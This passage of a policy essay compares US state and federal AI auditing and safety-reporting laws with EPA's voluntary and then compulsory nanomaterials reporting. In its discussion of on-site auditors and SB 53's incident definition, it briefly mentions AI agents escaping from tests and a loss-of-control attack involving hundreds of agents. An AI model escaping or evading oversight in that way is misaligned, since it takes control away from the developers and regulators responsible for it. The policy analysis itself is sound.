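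SB 813 creates a higher tier, the "independent verification organisation", for auditors who can show the state that they know how to assess AI risks. The bill lets developers pay these auditors at market rates but forbids any payment that depends on the result (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). This removes the most direct way to buy a good report, but it does not stop a developer from switching auditors the next year.

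Neither law requires developers to have an audit, and SB 813 explicitly rules out requiring one. Its incentive is that if someone sues a developer over harm caused by a model, an audit under the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to Mondaq, this may work as a mitigating factor. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that industry could not be left to "grade its own homework", but these laws still allow developers to assess themselves.

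This may explain why OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, supported both laws, as Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared that California would set up its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still being developed.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles SB 53. Large developers must publish their safety protocols and report incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has happened. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring independent safety audits. The conflict of interest remains if the developer still picks the auditor, but a developer that dismisses its auditor must replace it, and the new auditor may ask why the previous one was dismissed.

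The table compares the Accord with the laws of California and New York.

| | Whom it binds | Who enforces it | Heaviest consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Nobody legally | Nobody, unless the FTC treats a broken promise as deception | An FTC order |
| SB 53 | Frontier developers | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| AB 1405 | AI auditors | California's Government Operations Agency | Removal from the registry, referral to the attorney general |
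| SB 813 | Auditors who seek the higher tier | The same agency | Loss of the designation |
| RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | New York's attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

None of these laws relies on a government test of a model. The fines are also small for companies this large. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million in less than half an hour. The heaviest fines under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, grow with a company's turnover. A developer may worry more that a state will sue it and that it will have to produce its internal records in court.

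Nine days after signing the auditing laws, Newsom ordered his officials to carry them out about a year early. According to Mondaq, he also asked for expert recommendations by 16 November on placing verification organisations in frontier developers' offices, having those organisations check the developers' safety frameworks, and creating a government-verified "kill switch". An auditor working on site would be better placed to notice an agent escaping from a test than an institute given temporary access to the finished model.

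### Federal attempts to override the states

These laws could lose much of their force if Congress overrode them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump then tried to curb the laws without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 in December. It set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered "onerous", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In July 2026 the FTC sought comments on a statement that federal rules could implicitly displace laws like Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the FTC had the authority to override state law (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group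 EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)).

The administration has had more success with pressure than with legal arguments. Colorado replaced its act with a weaker one before any court ruled on the lawsuits xAI and the Justice Department had brought against it. In Utah, Fiefia's frontier AI bill used the same thresholds as SB 53 and would have required public safety plans and incident reports. After it passed a House committee without dissent, the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the "unfixable" bill. The bill died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)).

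Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the main federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, in the House on 23 July. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that they had circulated a draft in June with a three-year override of state laws. The bill covers developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and, like the Accord, calls for internal risk management and independent evaluation. In its original form it would have barred states from putting new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which make up most of what the state laws cover.

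On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a version of the bill that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and she may go ahead without him, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version's chances improved when Democrats won majorities in both houses in November. But the bill will have to start again when the new Congress meets in January, and Trump could veto it. Two of the three speakers on the December panel doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year.

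### Whether legislatures needed to test anything

State legislatures have imposed binding rules on AI developers, which the testing institutes could not do. Developers that voluntarily give the US centre access to their models must obey SB 53 or face a lawsuit, and California did not need anyone's permission to pass it. Legislators also had no access to lose, but they were open to other kinds of pressure. SB 1047 would have required yearly independent audits and a way to shut a model down. It was vetoed, and SB 53 then passed without either requirement. The Utah bill failed after a letter from the White House. A legislature may therefore soften its demands as much as an institute that fears losing access, although its reasons are easier to see because vetoes and votes are public.

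The state laws are weak in their technical content. SB 53 requires a developer to write and follow a safety framework, but the developer decides what the framework contains and how much risk is acceptable. A legislature with no tests of its own would find it hard to go further, because a legal limit on a model's capabilities requires a reliable way to measure them.

SB 53's definition of a critical incident illustrates the difficulty. Loss of control over a model counts by itself only if it kills or injures someone, which the Hugging Face attack did not. In an order issued a year after he signed the law, Newsom asked the experts whether the state should extend reporting to loss-of-control events. Professional agent testers might have suggested this extension earlier, though nobody in 2025 had seen an attack involving hundreds of agents.

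The laws leave room for an institute's work. Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must describe how it takes account of national and international standards. Auditors registering under AB 1405 must supply a procedure that refers to applicable standards, including those of NIST, the US centre's parent. California's agency must also consider government standards when it decides who qualifies for the higher tier. If the centre wrote a good standard for testing agents, state officials could hold auditors to it without new federal power. But the centre would first have to start publishing again, and developers could still choose not to adopt the standard and explain why.

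## Nanomaterials: voluntary reporting schemes and the rules that followed

In the 2000s, the British and American regulators of nanomaterials began by asking companies to submit safety data voluntarily. The American regulator later made much of the same reporting compulsory. California, by contrast, wrote its rules for AI developers without first testing a model.

Nanomaterials contain particles between about 1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) in at least one dimension. At that size a familiar substance can gain new properties (gold, for example, can look red or purple), and some of the changes may be harmful. The US Environmental Protection Agency's proposed rule *Chemical Substances When Manufactured or Processed as Nanoscale Materials* (2015) cites experiments on rats in which nanoparticles caused lung inflammation and tumours more readily than the same mass of larger particles.

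### Britain's scheme, 2006 to 2008

Britain's Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) proposed a voluntary reporting scheme for nanomaterials in March 2006. Defra (2006) explained that there was very little evidence about the risks, so officials could not easily tell whether existing controls were adequate. The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering supported the scheme as long as it did not delay research, and urged Defra to be ready to make reporting compulsory if few companies took part.

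The scheme opened that September for two years. It asked companies and academic researchers for data on the physical and toxic properties of their materials, according to Chemistry World's *UK Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs launches voluntary reporting scheme*. Lord Rooker, the minister responsible, called it "critical" that as many organisations as possible took part.

The UK's voluntary reporting scheme for nanomaterials drew few submissions. Defra had six by April 2007 and believed more were on the way (Bergeson, 2007, *Few Submissions Made Under UK’s Voluntary Reporting Scheme*). The total reached nine later that year. A government advisory committee thought better guidance would bring in more companies, and Defra planned to revise it (Bergeson, 2007, *DEFRA Will Publish Revised VRS Guidance*). The total was still nine the following May, by which time Defra was helping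 to fund a telephone survey of companies and researchers (Bergeson, 2008, *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme*).

The last count the American agency cited, in a January 2009 report, was 11 submissions to the British scheme, nine from industry and two from universities. That count does not show what share of the market the scheme covered, which also depends on how many organisations in Britain were working with nanomaterials.

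### The American programme, 2008 to 2009

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), the main American law on industrial chemicals, a company must notify EPA before it manufactures a new chemical. But EPA treats a chemical as new only if its molecular identity is new. A company that began making titanium dioxide, a common white pigment, in nanoscale particles therefore did not have to tell the agency.

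EPA set up the Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program partly to learn about these materials. EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009) describes two levels of participation. In the Basic Program, companies sent the information they already had about a material's properties, hazards and uses, and how they protected people from it. In the In-Depth Program, they would sponsor new safety tests. EPA wrote to, telephoned or met more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations to recruit them.

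Six months after EPA launched its voluntary reporting programme in January 2008, 16 companies and associations had reported on 91 materials. By December, 29 had reported on 123 materials. When the programme closed a year later, the totals had risen to only 31 and 132. Four companies had joined the In-Depth Program by December 2008, all of them with carbon nanotubes or another carbon nanoparticle. EPA concluded that "most companies are not inclined to voluntarily test their nanoscale materials".

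To estimate how much of the market the submissions covered, EPA compared them with two lists: the company Nanowerk's database of nanomaterials for sale and an inventory of consumer products kept by the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute. It counted a chemical as commercial if Nanowerk listed at least five forms of it, or if a single product in the inventory probably contained it. On this measure, 91 chemicals already in use were also likely to be on the market in nanoscale form. The submissions covered 28 of them, and companies reported commercial production for only 15.

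Coverage looks worse if each form counts separately, since one chemical can come in many sizes and shapes. EPA estimated that companies had not reported about 90% of the different nanoscale materials likely to be on sale. This figure is rough because the Wilson Center relied on manufacturers' claims and EPA included foreign suppliers whose materials might be imported. Still, better lists would probably not have closed so large a gap. The Environmental Defense Fund's *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data* (2009), a press release from an American campaign group, used the estimate as evidence that the voluntary approach had failed.

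Participating companies also decided what to send. Most described a material's properties, its uses and their own precautions. Very few sent studies of toxicity or of what happens to the material in the environment, and EPA was unsure whether each company had reported all its materials. This is good evidence from another industry for the information claim, though some of the omissions may be innocent, since a company that had never tested a material for toxicity had no results to send.

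EPA still judged the programme a success at its halfway point. In less than a year, it had obtained data that it would not otherwise have had. The submissions covered 12 of the 14 nanomaterials that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had chosen for joint safety testing. The programme also helped EPA find several companies that should have notified it about carbon nanotubes or similar materials under existing law, which may have given other companies a reason not to take part.

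The nanomaterials case gives little support to the self-restraint claim. EPA published the 90% estimate while it was still asking companies to join, and it wrote plainly that companies were unwilling to test. But EPA had less to lose than an AI institute does, since it could require reports by law if the volunteers left.

### The compulsory rule of 2017

Section 8(a) of the Toxic Substances Control Act lets EPA demand the records and reports it "may reasonably require" from manufacturers and processors. Congress passed the act in 1976, so EPA could have used this power before it asked companies to report voluntarily. In January 2009, EPA announced that it would consider using section 8(a) and requiring tests under section 4.

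EPA proposed the reporting rule in April 2015 and published the final version on 12 January 2017, nine years after the voluntary programme began. Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Proposes Reporting Requirements for Nanoscale Materials*, a law firm's note, attributes the delay before the proposal to a long review by the White House budget office. The final rule, EPA's *Chemical Substances When Manufactured or Processed as Nanoscale Materials* (2017), was to take effect that May, but the agency postponed it to 14 August, according to Steptoe's *EPA Delays Effective Date of Final Nanoscale Rule* (2017). Companies then had a year to report on materials they already made, so the first compulsory reports were due more than ten years after EPA first asked for the information.

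EPA gave gaps in the voluntary programme as its reason for making reporting mandatory. It adapted the programme's reporting form for the proposed rule, which asked for the same kinds of information. Companies that had already submitted data voluntarily did not have to send it again.

The programme also helped EPA decide which companies to exempt. Its usual rules exempt a company with annual sales below $40 million if it makes no more than 100,000 pounds of a substance a year at any one site. By 2015 EPA had reviewed more than 200 nanoscale substances, some from volunteers and some from the compulsory notices for new chemicals. For at least 170 of them, reported or estimated production was under 22,000 pounds. The usual exemption would have covered many of the companies EPA most wanted to hear from, so EPA used a limit based only on sales, which was $4 million in the proposal and $11 million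 in the final rule.

Industry objected to much of the proposal and disputed EPA's authority to ask about different physical forms of one chemical. The agency replied that it could reasonably require such reports. Some companies wanted exemptions for materials such as carbon black and silica, pointing out that EPA had proposed to exempt zinc oxide and nanoclays because scientists understood them well. EPA instead decided that it had given too much weight to the evidence on zinc oxide and nanoclays, and it removed their exemptions. The companies did gain some concessions, such as a clearer definition of which materials they had to report.

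The rule took a long time to produce but requires little. A company must report once on each distinct form of a material, and only what it knows or can reasonably find out. It does not have to run any tests, so the rule did not replace the In-Depth Program. A company should normally report a new form 135 days before production starts, but it may begin sooner without waiting for EPA's approval. EPA estimated that the rule would cost industry about $28 million in its first year and $3 million a year after that.

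### When companies cooperate voluntarily

Political scientists explain weak schemes of this kind by arguing that companies cooperate voluntarily under what Héritier and Eckert call the "shadow of hierarchy", when they expect legislation if they don't cooperate. In *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (2008), they found that the threat of legislation was an important incentive for self-regulation in the European paper and plastics industries. Case studies like these can show how companies responded to a threat, but not how many would have acted without one.

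Segerson and Miceli (1998) model this idea in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*. Suppose a company thinks there is a probability *p* of a law that would cost it *C*. The company gains by accepting any voluntary agreement that would prevent the law and costs less than *p* × *C*, so it will accept less when the law is less likely. If the law would cost $10 million, the company would accept an agreement costing up to $5 million when the chance of the law is 50%, but only up to $500,000 when the chance is 5%.

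Studies disagree on whether voluntary programmes change behaviour. In 1991 EPA invited companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. Releases fell as planned, but companies that were already cutting pollution may have been the keenest to join. Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, corrected for this in a study of chemical companies and found that joining had reduced releases. They also found that companies joined partly to avoid liability and the costs of compulsory rules. Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can Voluntary Pollution Prevention Programs Fulfill Their Promises?*, attributed the decline to a trend that had begun before the programme.

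The chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, did worse. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the pollution records of members and non-members over about a decade. Members did not improve faster, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly. The programme had no explicit penalties for members that fell behind, so a company could benefit from the programme's reputation without improving its own record. The White House Accord also lacks penalties and could fail in the same way, although it has few enough signatories for journalists to watch each one.

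The nanomaterial programme offers a rough test of the shadow of hierarchy. After EPA announced in January 2009 that it was considering a compulsory rule, only two more organisations reported by the end of the year, and they and the earlier volunteers added nine materials. The threat was vague and had no date, and it evidently had little effect. Companies that expected a slow process were right. Each company could also reason that its own report would not prevent a rule for the whole industry. Since the eventual rule covered only information that companies already had, they lost very little by waiting.

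### How AI differs

AI developers are less tempted to reason this way because there are so few of them. Five have agreements with the US centre, and if one withholds a model, officials notice, as the British did with Mythos 5.1. One developer's refusal could also provoke a law covering all of them. The threat of legislation should therefore work better on AI developers than it did on nanomaterial companies, if they believe it. The British AI minister's August 2026 warning of possible legislation was about as vague as EPA's.

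Participation is much wider in AI. Most nanomaterial companies gave EPA nothing, while the leading American developers have let government testers use unreleased models, partly because they get useful findings back, whereas EPA mainly collected paperwork. An estimate like EPA's 90% would therefore be of little use for AI. It is more useful to ask how much of each model the testers see and for how long. The In-Depth Program is the better comparison because it asked companies for something new and costly, and very few agreed.

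Repeating EPA's timetable would be much more dangerous with AI because it develops so quickly. A nanomaterial can stay on sale unchanged for years, so a late report may still describe it accurately. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 less than three months after Fable 5, a shorter interval than the 135 days' notice in EPA's rule. A government that took nine years to move from voluntary to compulsory reporting would be writing rules for models that nobody used any more. A standing duty to report each new model, like EPA's for each new form of a material, would avoid part of this problem if officials could read the reports quickly enough.

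The US centre also lacks EPA's power to follow a disappointing voluntary programme with a binding rule without a new law from Congress. It would need another part of the government to act. Biden's reporting order set a much shorter timetable than EPA's rule, but it did not survive the next change of president. EPA's rule, which the agency made under a statute through public consultation, survived the 2017 change of president with a three-month delay.

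An AI reporting rule modelled on EPA's would not be licensing, which Executive Order 14409 expressly does not authorise, because a company could release its model without waiting for permission.
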